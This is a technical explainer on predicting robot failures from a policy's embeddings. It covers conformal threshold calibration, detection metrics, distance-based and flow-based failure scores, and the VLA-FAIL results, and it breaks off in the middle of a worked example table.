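# Predicting robot failures from a policy's internal embeddings

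## Robot policies, embeddings and failure scores

A robot policy is a program that maps a robot's observations, such as camera images and joint angles, to its next movements. Most current policies for grasping, stacking or folding are neural networks that engineers train on recordings of people controlling the robot to perform the task. These policies work well in scenes that resemble the recordings, but in other scenes they fail in ways that are hard to foresee. They usually have no check for whether the task is going well. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detection across many tasks, reports simulated tests in which two policies each missed a grasp and then continued with the placing motion.

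One way to check for likely failure is to use the policy's embeddings. As the network turns an image into a movement, it computes an embedding, a vector of numbers that summarises its current input. A second, much smaller program reads this vector at every step and computes a failure score, which should be higher when failure is more likely. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. Reading the embedding adds little computation because the policy already produces it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the embedding contains enough information to distinguish failing attempts from successful ones.

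### From camera image to action chunk

In imitation learning, the network receives an observation from a demonstration and learns to output the actions that the demonstrator took next. An encoder compresses the observation's images into an embedding, and an action head turns the embedding into an action chunk, a short sequence of $H$ future actions. The robot executes the first few actions of the chunk, then computes a new chunk from a new observation. Planning a sequence keeps consecutive movements consistent, and replanning before the chunk ends lets the robot react to unexpected changes.

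People do the same task in different ways. Some go round an obstacle on the left and some on the right, and the average of the two is a collision. Many recent action heads therefore sample a chunk from a learned distribution. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, did this with a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. Their encoder is a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, with a separate copy for each camera. Its outputs for the last few time steps, joined end to end, form the embedding $O_t$. The action head starts from random numbers in the shape of a chunk, $A^K$, and removes noise from them in $K$ rounds:

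$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon_\theta$ is a network that estimates the noise in $A^k$, given the embedding. The parameters $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ control the size of each correction and the fresh noise added in each round. To train the network, the researchers add known noise to a demonstrated chunk and penalise the squared error of the estimate. The encoder runs once per chunk, and only the noise estimate repeats. With ten rounds, the whole calculation took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

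Flow matching is a similar method. The action head learns a velocity field that carries random noise towards a demonstrated chunk, and it generates a new chunk by following the field in small steps, $A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t)$, from $\tau = 0$ to $\tau = 1$. *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) joins such a head to a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text from the web. This makes a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single policy that follows written instructions on many tasks. It takes in two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles. PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters, processes the images and text. The action expert, which adds 300 million parameters, generates a chunk of 50 actions in ten steps. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes a later model in the series that keeps this layout but has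 a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an 860-million-parameter action expert.

OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, outputs its actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. In the *FailureSpot* (2026) experiments on step-by-step failure detection, $\pi_0$ executed 5 of its 50 planned actions before replanning, while OpenVLA planned and executed one action at a time. Scores that compare overlapping chunks therefore cannot be computed for OpenVLA.

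The embedding is easy to locate in a diffusion policy, because everything the action head receives about the scene passes through $O_t$. A VLA has no such bottleneck. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor of $\pi_0$, the action expert attends to the keys and values that the backbone stores for all its tokens (*Finetuning VLAs for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2026). To get a single vector, researchers must choose a layer and a way to merge many token vectors. *SAFE* uses the final layer, just before the model turns its activations into actions. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) read layer 18 of $\pi_{0.5}$ and layer 16 of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. They average the token vectors separately for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction, then join the three averages into one vector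 of 6,144 numbers.

### Rollouts and the supply of failures

A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the starting scene until the robot finishes or runs out of time. Afterwards a person or a simulator labels it a success or a failure. Some researchers also mark the failure onset, the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a person would step in.

Many failure scores use only successful rollouts, for practical reasons. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, note that provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that possible failures are too varied to cover with labelled examples. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, describe several ways a single policy failed at one task, putting a square on a peg. The square slipped out of the gripper early or late,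 it came to rest on the peg at various tilts, or the robot never picked it up. They also cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 real-robot trajectories, roughly two hours of running, to train a classifier of failure types.

Failures are also rare when a policy is good. Podolinsky and colleagues found that $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T succeed on most episodes of LIBERO, a common simulated benchmark. To collect more failures, they had to obstruct the main camera's view in half of the episodes. Even then, they collected only 110 failures for one policy and 169 for the other, in 500 rollouts each.

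Failures are not always scarce. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 rollouts on eight real tabletop tasks, and 254 of them failed. *SAFE* gives VLA success rates of 30 to 60% on unfamiliar tasks. Labeling is also cheap, since a commercial video model annotated the failed episodes for about one cent each. The harder problem seems to be that failures from one setting are a poor sample of failures in another. Failed grasps made up 57% of the failures on the real arm but 9% in LIBERO-X, a simulated suite with 218 tasks in this study, where the most common mistake was acting on the wrong object.

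### The alarm rule and a simple calibration

A failure score is a number $s_t$, not necessarily a probability, that a program computes at each step from the rollout so far. The alarm rule flags a rollout at the first step where $s_t$ exceeds a threshold. One crossing flags the whole rollout, so with a constant threshold, a rollout avoids an alarm only if its highest score is at or below that threshold.

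This suggests a way to choose the threshold. Suppose an engineer has 50 successful rollouts and will accept false alarms on 10% of successes. The engineer takes the maximum score of each rollout, sorts the 50 maxima and uses the 46th smallest as the threshold. The position comes from

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts and $\alpha$ the target. Here $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, which rounds up to 46.

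This works because the maximum score of a 51st successful rollout under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the joint ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it is in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/51, or 9.8%. Using the 45th smallest value as the threshold, since 45 is 90% of 50, would raise that chance to 6/51, or 11.8%. The method is called conformal prediction, and it requires no knowledge of how the scores are distributed. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) shows that, in general, a new success stays within the threshold with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves a version of the rank argument that breaks ties between scores at random.

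Small calibration sets limit which targets can be used. Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration in each real-robot run, too few for the formula to give a finite threshold for targets below about 7%.

The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration rollouts and the new one would not change their joint probability. This holds for repeated runs of one policy on the same mix of tasks and starting scenes, but generally not for a new task or a moved camera. The 9.8% false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. For any one set of 50, the true rate typically lies about four percentage points above or below it. Both effects appeared in 14 simulated runs by Podolinsky and colleagues, where thresholds from this rule met their false-alarm targets in 57 to 71% of runs on the calibration tasks and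 in at most 21% on unseen tasks.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because the calculation uses no failed rollouts. A score of pure random noise, calibrated the same way, would also meet the guarantee, and it would flag about 10% of successes and, if all rollouts had the same length, about 10% of failures. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, prove this kind of bound on false alarms for a score based on the policy's actions, and Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the recognition of successes. A bound on missed failures requires failed rollouts in the calibration set. Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated for both errors at once. For most of their target error rates, the procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs because the data could not support those rates. Several groups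 also vary the threshold during a rollout, which does not change how the guarantee works.

### Measuring a detector

Once the threshold is fixed, each test rollout either raises an alarm or does not, and four standard measures follow.

- The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm at any step.
- The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm at any step.
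- The true-negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR.

Balanced accuracy corrects for test sets with unequal numbers of successes and failures. If 20% of rollouts fail, a detector that never raises an alarm classifies 80% of all rollouts correctly, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

ROC-AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low, so it does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the chance that a random failed rollout scores above a random successful one. For instance, three failed and four successful rollouts make 12 pairs, and if the failed rollout scores higher in nine of them, the ROC-AUC is 75%. *SAFE* computes it from the highest score in each rollout, which matches the alarm rule. A high ROC-AUC means that the score ranks rollouts well, but calibration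 on a few successes may still fail to find a good threshold.

These measures also don't reflect how early an alarm comes. Römer and colleagues observe that a detector could probably reach high accuracy by waiting until the last step, when its warning is useless, and could reach a perfect detection time by flagging every rollout at the first step. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore report a stricter detection rate, which counts an alarm only if it comes at or before the failure onset. Rollout length can also be misleading, since failed attempts often run longer and so build up higher cumulative scores.

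### How many alarms are true

An operator who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the robot is really failing. The answer depends on how often the policy fails in the first place. If $\pi$ is the share of rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

When a robot rarely fails, most of a detector's interruptions may be false alarms, even if the detector looks trustworthy on a balanced test set. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and 20% of 1,000 rollouts fail. It flags 180 of the 200 failures and 80 of the 800 successes, so about 69% of its 260 alarms are true. If the policy improves until only 5% of rollouts fail, about 32% of the same detector's alarms are true. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and successes, such as the real-robot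 data in *SAFE*, 90% would be true.

### Families of failure scores

Failure scores differ in the signal they use, in whether fitting them requires failed rollouts, and in running time. Running time can be judged against the time between two calls to the policy. In the LIBERO-X simulations of Podolinsky and colleagues, GR00T takes 54 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions, and the robot needs a new chunk every 400 milliseconds. Most scores can easily be computed between calls.

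The main exceptions are action-based scores that need many sampled chunks. Agia and colleagues compare the distributions of successive plans, and Xu and colleagues drew 256 chunks per step to reproduce that method. Sampling is particularly slow for large VLAs. In *SAFE*, drawing ten chunks instead of one slowed $\pi_0$ by a factor of 1.5 and a related model by 2.2. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids the extra sampling by comparing only the overlapping parts of chunks the policy has already generated, and combines this check with a distance score on the last layer's embedding.

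The timings below come from different machines and policies, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Score family | Takes in | Needs failed rollouts? | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the embeddings of successful rollouts | Embedding | No, though some versions also measure the distance to failed ones | 0.1 to 0.4 ms with a compact summary of the stored data; 13 ms and 3 GB of memory with a full nearest-neighbour search (Podolinsky and colleagues) |
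| Learned density of successful embeddings (logpZO) | Embedding | No | 33 to 40 ms (Xu and colleagues) |
| Novelty network (random network distillation) | Embedding, in some versions with the action chunk | No | One pass through two small networks |
| Probe, a small classifier | Embedding, current or accumulated over the rollout | Yes | Under 1 ms (*SAFE*) |
| Forecast from a world model, which predicts future observations or embeddings | Present observation or embedding, often with planned actions | Yes, if a failure classifier reads the forecast | At least one extra pass through the world model |
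| Action-based score | One or more action chunks | Usually not | Very little when it reuses existing chunks; 21 ms with 10 samples (Podolinsky and colleagues); 1.45 s with 256 (Xu and colleagues) |

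## Distance from the embeddings of successful rollouts

One of the simplest failure scores is the distance between the current embedding and the embeddings from successful rollouts. An engineer runs the policy over a reference set of successful rollouts and stores the resulting embeddings, or a summary of them. At each step of a new rollout, a program measures how far the current embedding is from the stored ones. This is called a one-class score because it uses only successful rollouts, and it needs no additional neural network. It helps only if embeddings from failed rollouts differ from those from successful ones.

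The method comes from image classification. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Kimin Lee and colleagues, 2018) used the Mahalanobis distance to compare a classifier's features for a new image with those for its training images, in order to find out-of-distribution (OOD) images, those unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Yiyou Sun and colleagues, 2022) instead measured the distance to the nearest stored training features.

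The reference set can be the human demonstrations used to train the policy or the policy's own successful rollouts. It should not include the calibration rollouts, which are used to set the alarm threshold. If it did, and the score were the distance to the nearest reference embedding, every calibration rollout would score zero at every step. The threshold would then be zero, and every new rollout would raise an alarm.

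### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding is from the average, relative to how much the reference data vary in that direction. From $n$ reference embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each with $d$ numbers, the engineer computes a mean and a covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\mu)(e_i-\mu)^\top$$

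The distance of a new embedding $e$ is then

$$D(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e-\mu)}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the embeddings of successful rollouts have mean zero and covariance $\mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$, so their standard deviation is 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. The point $(3, 0)$ has a Mahalanobis distance of $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$ from the mean, and the point $(0, 1.5)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{2.25/0.25} = 3$. Their Euclidean distances are in the reverse order, 3 and 1.5. The second point has the larger Mahalanobis distance because it lies in a direction in which successful rollouts vary little.

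Over the reference embeddings, the squared distance averages exactly $d$, the number of values in each embedding, so a squared distance of 1,000 is ordinary when $d = 1{,}024$. Because the raw value means little by itself, the threshold has to come from calibration rollouts.

The formula uses the inverse of $\Sigma$, which does not exist when there are too few reference embeddings. A set of $n$ embeddings varies in at most $n-1$ directions, and the estimated variance in every other direction is zero. Podolinsky and colleagues use embeddings of 6,144 numbers, and their dataset has about 90 embeddings per rollout, so a covariance matrix estimated from fewer than about 68 rollouts has no inverse. In practice more rollouts are needed, because neighbouring steps of a rollout are very similar.

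The usual remedy is to replace $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction. The choice of $\lambda$ matters most in directions where the reference data do not vary. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, a shift of 0.01 in such a direction adds $0.01^2/10^{-6} = 100$ to the squared distance. With a very large $\lambda$, the score ranks embeddings by their Euclidean distance from the mean.

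A single mean and covariance also fit poorly when a task has separate phases. Suppose one number in the embedding is close to $-5$ while the robot reaches and close to $+5$ while it places. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation about 5, so a value of 0, which never occurred in a successful attempt, gets the lowest possible score. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), a project on humanoid robots in shops, avoids this by fitting a mixture of several Gaussians and taking the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one. Its tool works on the part of the GR00T policy that encodes the robot's own configuration. It also computes how unusual each joint's position is, so that an operator can see which joint caused a high score.

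Even so, the plain version has done well as a baseline. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) computes the Mahalanobis distance of a policy's embedding of a point cloud (a set of measured 3D points) and sums it over the rollout. This score was more stable than the other distances the study tried.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the reference data. It keeps every reference embedding and averages the distance from the new one to the $k$ closest:

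$$d_k(e) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lVert e - e_{(j)}\rVert$$

where $e_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th closest reference embedding. In the example with two phases, a value of 0 is now about 5 away from its nearest neighbours and gets a high score. With $k=1$, a single odd moment in a successful rollout, such as a fumble from which the robot recovered, makes everything near it look normal. A larger $k$ reduces this effect. The *SAFE* experiments tried values of 1, 5 and 10.

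Cosine distance, $1 - \frac{e\cdot e_i}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$, compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. This helps if an embedding's length varies for reasons unrelated to the task, but it loses information if a failing policy's activations grow or shrink as a whole. For embeddings scaled to length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both find the same nearest neighbours.

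Neither version rescales the directions as the Mahalanobis distance does, so a few coordinates with large natural variation can dominate the result and mask a small but informative change in a coordinate that normally varies little.

*DistAL* (2026) uses a nearest-neighbour distance in a VLA's vision embedding as a reward in further training, so states far from the training data get a lower reward. It also gives failed episodes a separate large penalty, because a robot can stay close to familiar states for a whole episode and never finish the task. An alarm based on distance alone would miss this kind of failure.

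### PCA and k-means

PCA-kmeans replaces the stored embeddings with a few dozen typical ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the reference embeddings vary most, and the program projects every embedding onto the top few. The k-means algorithm then groups the projected embeddings into $K$ clusters and computes the centre, or centroid, of each. At runtime, the program projects the new embedding the same way and scores it by its distance to the nearest centroid.

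Huihan Liu et al. (2024) devised the method for the image embeddings of a visual world model. Their system also learned from failed trajectories. Xu et al. and Römer et al. adapted the method to the policy's own embeddings, using 64 centroids and data from successful rollouts only. Xu et al. compared it with eight other scores in 16 comparisons in simulation, and it was never the most accurate.

One possible reason is that PCA discards the directions in which successes vary least, where a small deviation is most unusual. If we keep only the first principal component in the two-dimensional example, the point $(0, 1.5)$ lands on the mean and looks normal, although it has the higher Mahalanobis distance.

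### Subtracting the distance to failures

Some published results for "Mahalanobis" or "nearest-neighbour" scores come from a different method. In the *SAFE* experiments and those of Podolinsky and colleagues, the distance baselines use two reference sets, one from successful rollouts and one from failed ones:

$$s = d(e, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e, E_{\text{fail}})$$

The score is high when the embedding is far from the successes and close to the failures. This version needs failed rollouts, so it is no longer a one-class score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which uses the same kind of baseline, notes that standard OOD scores use only embeddings from successful rollouts and that adding the failures is an extension.

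The one-class score and the difference between the two distances can disagree about an unfamiliar scene. Suppose a new object moves the embedding to a distance of 10 from the successes and 11 from the failures. The one-class score is 10, which may well raise an alarm, but the difference is $-1$, which slightly favours success. Subtracting cancels the novelty that raises both distances, and the result is roughly a likelihood ratio between failure and success.

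The failed set is noisy, however, because the *SAFE* baselines put every step of a failed rollout into it, including the early steps before anything went wrong. These steps resemble the start of a successful rollout, so a new embedding near them is close to both sets, and its score barely helps predict failure.

*SAFE* gives the ROC-AUC of the four distances in this two-set form. The simulation columns average four combinations of policy and benchmark, and the real-robot columns come from 13 tasks on a Franka arm. Neither reference set includes rollouts from the unseen tasks.

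| Two-set distance | Simulation, seen tasks | Simulation, unseen tasks | Real robot, seen tasks | Real robot, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 80% | 67% | 76% | 54% |
| Euclidean neighbours | 81% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Cosine neighbours | 81% | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| PCA-kmeans | 64% | 58% | 52% | 50% |

The first three perform similarly on seen tasks. Their differences on unseen tasks are hard to interpret, because the results vary widely with the choice of held-out tasks. PCA-kmeans is clearly the weakest, and on the real robot it is no better than guessing.

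Podolinsky and colleagues found that performance fell more steeply when the new tasks required a skill absent from the reference data. They measured the share of failures flagged by the time the failure begins, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random scores would average at most 20%. The two-set Mahalanobis score fell from 71% on seen tasks to 16% on tasks with a new skill, and the Euclidean neighbour score fell from 69% to 19%. Adding failures to the reference data evidently does not make distance scores generalise to new behaviour.

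### Memory and running time

Podolinsky and colleagues also measured what the two-set scores cost on LIBERO-X, using an RTX 4090 graphics card and, separately, four processor threads.

| Two-set distance | Time to fit | Memory | Per step, GPU | Per step, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 15 s | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.4 ms |
| Euclidean neighbours | 0.4 s | 3,056 MB | 13 ms | 369 ms |
| PCA-kmeans | 40 s | 1.6 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.06 ms |

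The Mahalanobis method uses nearly all of its memory to store two matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 numbers, one for each class. At four bytes per number, each matrix takes 151 MB, so a one-class version would need about half the memory. The size of the matrices depends on the size of the embedding and doesn't change as the reference set grows.

The neighbour search has no such limit. Its 3,056 MB is enough for about 124,000 embeddings, and the program compares each new embedding with all of them. On the processor, this takes almost all of the 400 ms between policy calls in the simulation. The real robot in the same study calls its policy every 120 ms, so a search over that many embeddings would take about three call intervals. Since the Mahalanobis score was about as accurate on seen tasks, there seems little reason to run a full neighbour search on a robot without a graphics card.

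### VLA-FAIL: a distance paired with action consistency

*VLA-FAIL*, from June 2026, thoroughly tests a one-class Mahalanobis score on large policies. Researchers in Karlsruhe fitted the score once to the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, and paired it with a check on whether consecutive action chunks agree. The detector needs no failed rollouts, and raises an alarm when either the score or the check crosses its threshold.

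The distance half reads the last layer of the action expert, where the policy has one feature vector, or token, for each of the $H$ actions in the chunk. A final linear layer turns each token into an action. In a flow-matching policy, these features also depend on the random noise from which the chunk starts, so the same camera image gives different features on different calls. The researchers therefore draw one noise vector, reuse it on every call, and read the features at the first flow step. The policy normally receives pure noise at that step, so the fixed vector is not an unusual input. This takes one extra pass through the action expert, but that pass can run in parallel with sampling the real chunk.

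Each token position $j$ gets its own mean and covariance, and the score is the largest squared distance over the positions:

$$s_t = \max_{j\in\{1,\dots,H\}}\,(f_j-\mu_j)^\top(\Sigma_j+\lambda I)^{-1}(f_j-\mu_j)$$

Here $f_j$ is the current feature vector at position $j$, with 1,024 numbers, and $\lambda$ is $10^{-6}$. For one policy on a task with a toy mixer, replacing a single shared mean and covariance with separate ones for each position raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.74 to 0.98. The researchers suggest that actions further in the future are harder to predict and need different features.

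When the robot replans after $R$ actions, the consistency half compares the $H-R$ actions left in the old chunk with the start of the new one, which covers the same time steps. For each coordinate of the gripper's position, the program averages the absolute difference between the two plans and divides it by the range of the planned motion. A disagreement of 1 cm counts as 0.5 when the plan covers 2 cm and as 0.05 when it covers 20 cm, because errors do more harm during slow, precise work. A minimum range keeps the score from becoming very large when the robot stands still.

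A policy may also change its plan once for good reasons, so the program smooths the mismatch $\hat{c}_t$ over time:

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.1\,\hat{c}_t$$

If a constant mismatch begins after a period of agreement, the smoothed score takes seven policy calls to reach half its final value. The distance component needs no smoothing and can react immediately.

The researchers tested two VLAs, $\pi_{0.5}$ and the smaller X-VLA (0.9 billion parameters). They fine-tuned each model on 100 demonstrations per task for six real tasks, such as stacking blocks or putting cubes in a drawer, and ran roughly 80 or more test rollouts per task. Many of these rollouts began from unfamiliar layouts in which the task was still possible. Every rollout ran to its full time limit, even after a success, so that its length could not indicate whether it had succeeded.

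The next table gives precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the detection rate). Each half of the table uses a constant threshold, set from 20 successful rollouts with a target of 5% false alarms. For Cups, *VLA-FAIL* reports identical figures for both policies, apparently by mistake, so the table omits the $\pi_{0.5}$ row.

| Task and policy | Distance alone: precision / recall | Consistency alone: precision / recall | Either: precision / recall | Either: false-alarm rate |
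|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 100% / 7% | 100% / 47% | 100% / 52% | 0% |
| Blocks, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% / 3% | 90% / 82% | 90% / 82% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 89% / 96% | 100% / 40% | 89% / 96% | 7% |
| Drawer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 73% / 61% | 52% / 50% | 52% / 69% | 33% |
| Cups, X-VLA | 88% / 44% | 98% / 94% | 94% / 96% | 8% |
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 97% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 14% |
| Kitchen, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 17% / 1% | 97% / 89% | 95% / 89% | 12% |
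| Stack T, X-VLA | 100% / 87% | 100% / 89% | 100% / 89% | 0% |
| Stack T, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% / 53% | 100% / 35% | 100% / 66% | 0% |
| Mixer, X-VLA | 98% / 89% | 98% / 90% | 98% / 92% | 17% |
| Mixer, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 100% / 24% | 100% / 17% | 100% / 33% | 0% |

Averaged over these rows, recall is 51% for the distance, 67% for the consistency check and 79% for the two combined. Each method often detects failures that the other misses. On Drawer with X-VLA, the distance detects more than twice as many failures as the consistency check, but on Blocks it detects almost none.

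Some of the very low recalls come from calibration. With 20 rollouts and a 5% target, the conformal formula selects the highest of the 20 maximum scores, so a single unusual success sets the threshold. On Blocks with $\pi_{0.5}$, the distance had a recall of 3%, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which does not depend on one threshold, was 0.73. Guessing would give about 0.44, the share of rollouts that failed. On Kitchen with $\pi_{0.5}$, however, the distance itself was unreliable. The area averaged 0.62, against 0.53 for guessing, and varied widely with the noise vector drawn.

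Combining two alarms also adds their false alarms. Each alarm should flag about one successful rollout in 21, so the two together may flag nearly 10%. The false-alarm rate on Drawer was 33%, well above that. Precision was high elsewhere largely because the policies failed so often. On Mixer with X-VLA, about 89% of the test rollouts were failures, so precision was 98% despite a false-alarm rate of 17%. If only 20% of rollouts failed, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 58%.

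The simulated tests show this effect. LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, supplied about 9,600 rollouts per policy, and $\pi_{0.5}$ failed in only 10 to 23% of them, depending on the task suite. On those rollouts, the pair had a recall of 78 to 94% and a precision of 48 to 79%. For X-VLA, which failed in 33 to 41% of its rollouts, recall was 74 to 99% and precision was 80 to 89%.

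In these simulations, adding the distance to the consistency check did not make the detector more accurate. The average area under the precision-recall curve went from 0.96 to 0.94 with X-VLA and from 0.75 to 0.72 with $\pi_{0.5}$. Adding the distance did give earlier warnings with X-VLA. The researchers measured when the alarm came in a failed rollout, as a fraction of the rollout's length, counting missed failures as 1 and averaging over levels of precision. This fraction fell from 0.27 to 0.18 with X-VLA but hardly changed with $\pi_{0.5}$, from 0.46 to 0.47, so the earlier warning may depend on the policy.

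The full method adds little overhead at run time. On an RTX 5090, it lengthened a policy call from 77 to 78 ms for $\pi_{0.5}$ and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA, and raised memory use by less than half a percent. Fitting took a little over an hour per policy on one task, almost all of it spent computing features for the demonstrations. An engineer who has a policy's weights but not its fine-tuning data cannot do the fitting.

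In the rollouts, the consistency check worked best when an unfamiliar scene made the robot jerk from one plan to another. The distance tended to find more failures when the policy repeated the same attempt in a loop or fell back on a default motion that did not fit the scene. Both halves can miss a policy that stops smoothly halfway through a task, or one that carries out the wrong instruction with smooth, familiar movements.

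## Flow models of successful embeddings

A flow model is a neural network that learns the distribution of successful embeddings by mapping them to random noise with a known distribution. It doesn't need to fit a single mean and covariance or search through stored embeddings. A new embedding looks suspicious if the model gives it a low probability density or maps it to an unlikely noise vector. Both measures are one-class scores.

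*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), a test of image segmentation networks, argued early on for fitting flows to embeddings rather than images. Embeddings follow a simpler distribution than images, so a smaller flow and shorter training are enough. The fitted flow also takes much less memory than the embeddings.

### The change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an embedding $x$ to a noise vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length. Training pushes the noise vectors of the data towards a standard normal distribution. The density of the embedding is then

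$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second factor, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. Suppose that in one dimension $f$ doubles distances near $x$. An interval of width 0.1 becomes one of width 0.2 that holds the same probability, so the density at $x$ is twice the density at $z$.

Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, so designers build flows from layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, then keeps $a$ unchanged and replaces $b$ with $(b + t(a)) \odot \exp(s(a))$, where a neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from $a$. The layer can be inverted exactly because its output still contains $a$. Its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. A flow stacks many such layers, and training maximises the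 average log-density of the data.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation. The embedding $O$ is the starting point, a network $f_\theta$ gives the velocity, and the endpoint is the noise vector $Z$:

$$\frac{dx}{ds} = f_\theta(x(s), s), \qquad x(0) = O, \quad x(1) = Z$$

The network can have any architecture, because running the equation backwards inverts the map. The log-density is

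$$\log p(O) = \log \mathcal{N}(Z; 0, I) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot f_\theta(x(s), s)\,ds$$

The divergence $\nabla\!\cdot f_\theta$ is the sum of the derivatives $\partial f_i/\partial x_i$ over all $d$ coordinates. It gives the rate at which nearby points spread apart, and its integral replaces the log-determinant.

Flow matching trains the network without solving the equation. The training program picks a successful embedding $O$, a random noise vector $Z$ and a time $s$ between 0 and 1, and minimises

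$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_\theta\big(O + s(Z-O),\, s\big) - (Z - O) \big\rVert^2$$

The input is a point on the straight line from $O$ to $Z$, and the target is the velocity along that line. The action head of $\pi_0$ learns the same way but in the other direction, from noise to actions. Lines from different pairs cross, and the network can output only one velocity at each point. With a squared-error loss, its best output is the average of $Z - O$ over all the pairs whose lines pass through that point at time $s$.

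### logpO and logpZO

Xu and colleagues' method, FAIL-Detect, derives two failure scores from one such flow, fitted to the training demonstrations. The flow's input is a vector that combines the image features from the policy's encoder with the robot's state, both taken from the last two observations. The vector has 274 numbers for the simulated task of putting a square on a peg and 6,732 for a real task in which two arms clean up a spill.

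The first score, logpO, is the log-density, and a low value counts as a sign of failure. Computing it requires the integrated divergence, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. An exact value takes $d$ derivatives at every solver step, while the usual random estimates need less computation but are noisy.

The second score, logpZO, is the squared length of the noise vector, $\lVert Z \rVert^2$. Writing out the log-density shows the relation between the two:

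$$-\log p(O) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert Z\rVert^2 - \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot f_\theta\,ds + \text{const}$$

logpZO keeps the first term and drops the integral. It therefore measures how likely the noise vector is, which is a different question from how likely the embedding is. In practice it was the most consistent of the nine scores that Xu and colleagues compared. It rose sharply when the square slipped from the gripper, and when a robot's second fold of a towel failed. They also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple state readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the image features.

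### What the missing term does

A one-dimensional example shows what the score loses without the integral. Suppose successful embeddings form two equal clusters at $-3$ and $+3$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. In one dimension an exact flow must preserve order, so it sends each point to the standard normal value at the same percentile. The median goes to 0, and the 75th percentile goes to 0.67.

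| Embedding $x$ | Position | $z$ | logpZO, $z^2$ | Density $p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Empty midpoint | 0 | 0 | $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$ |
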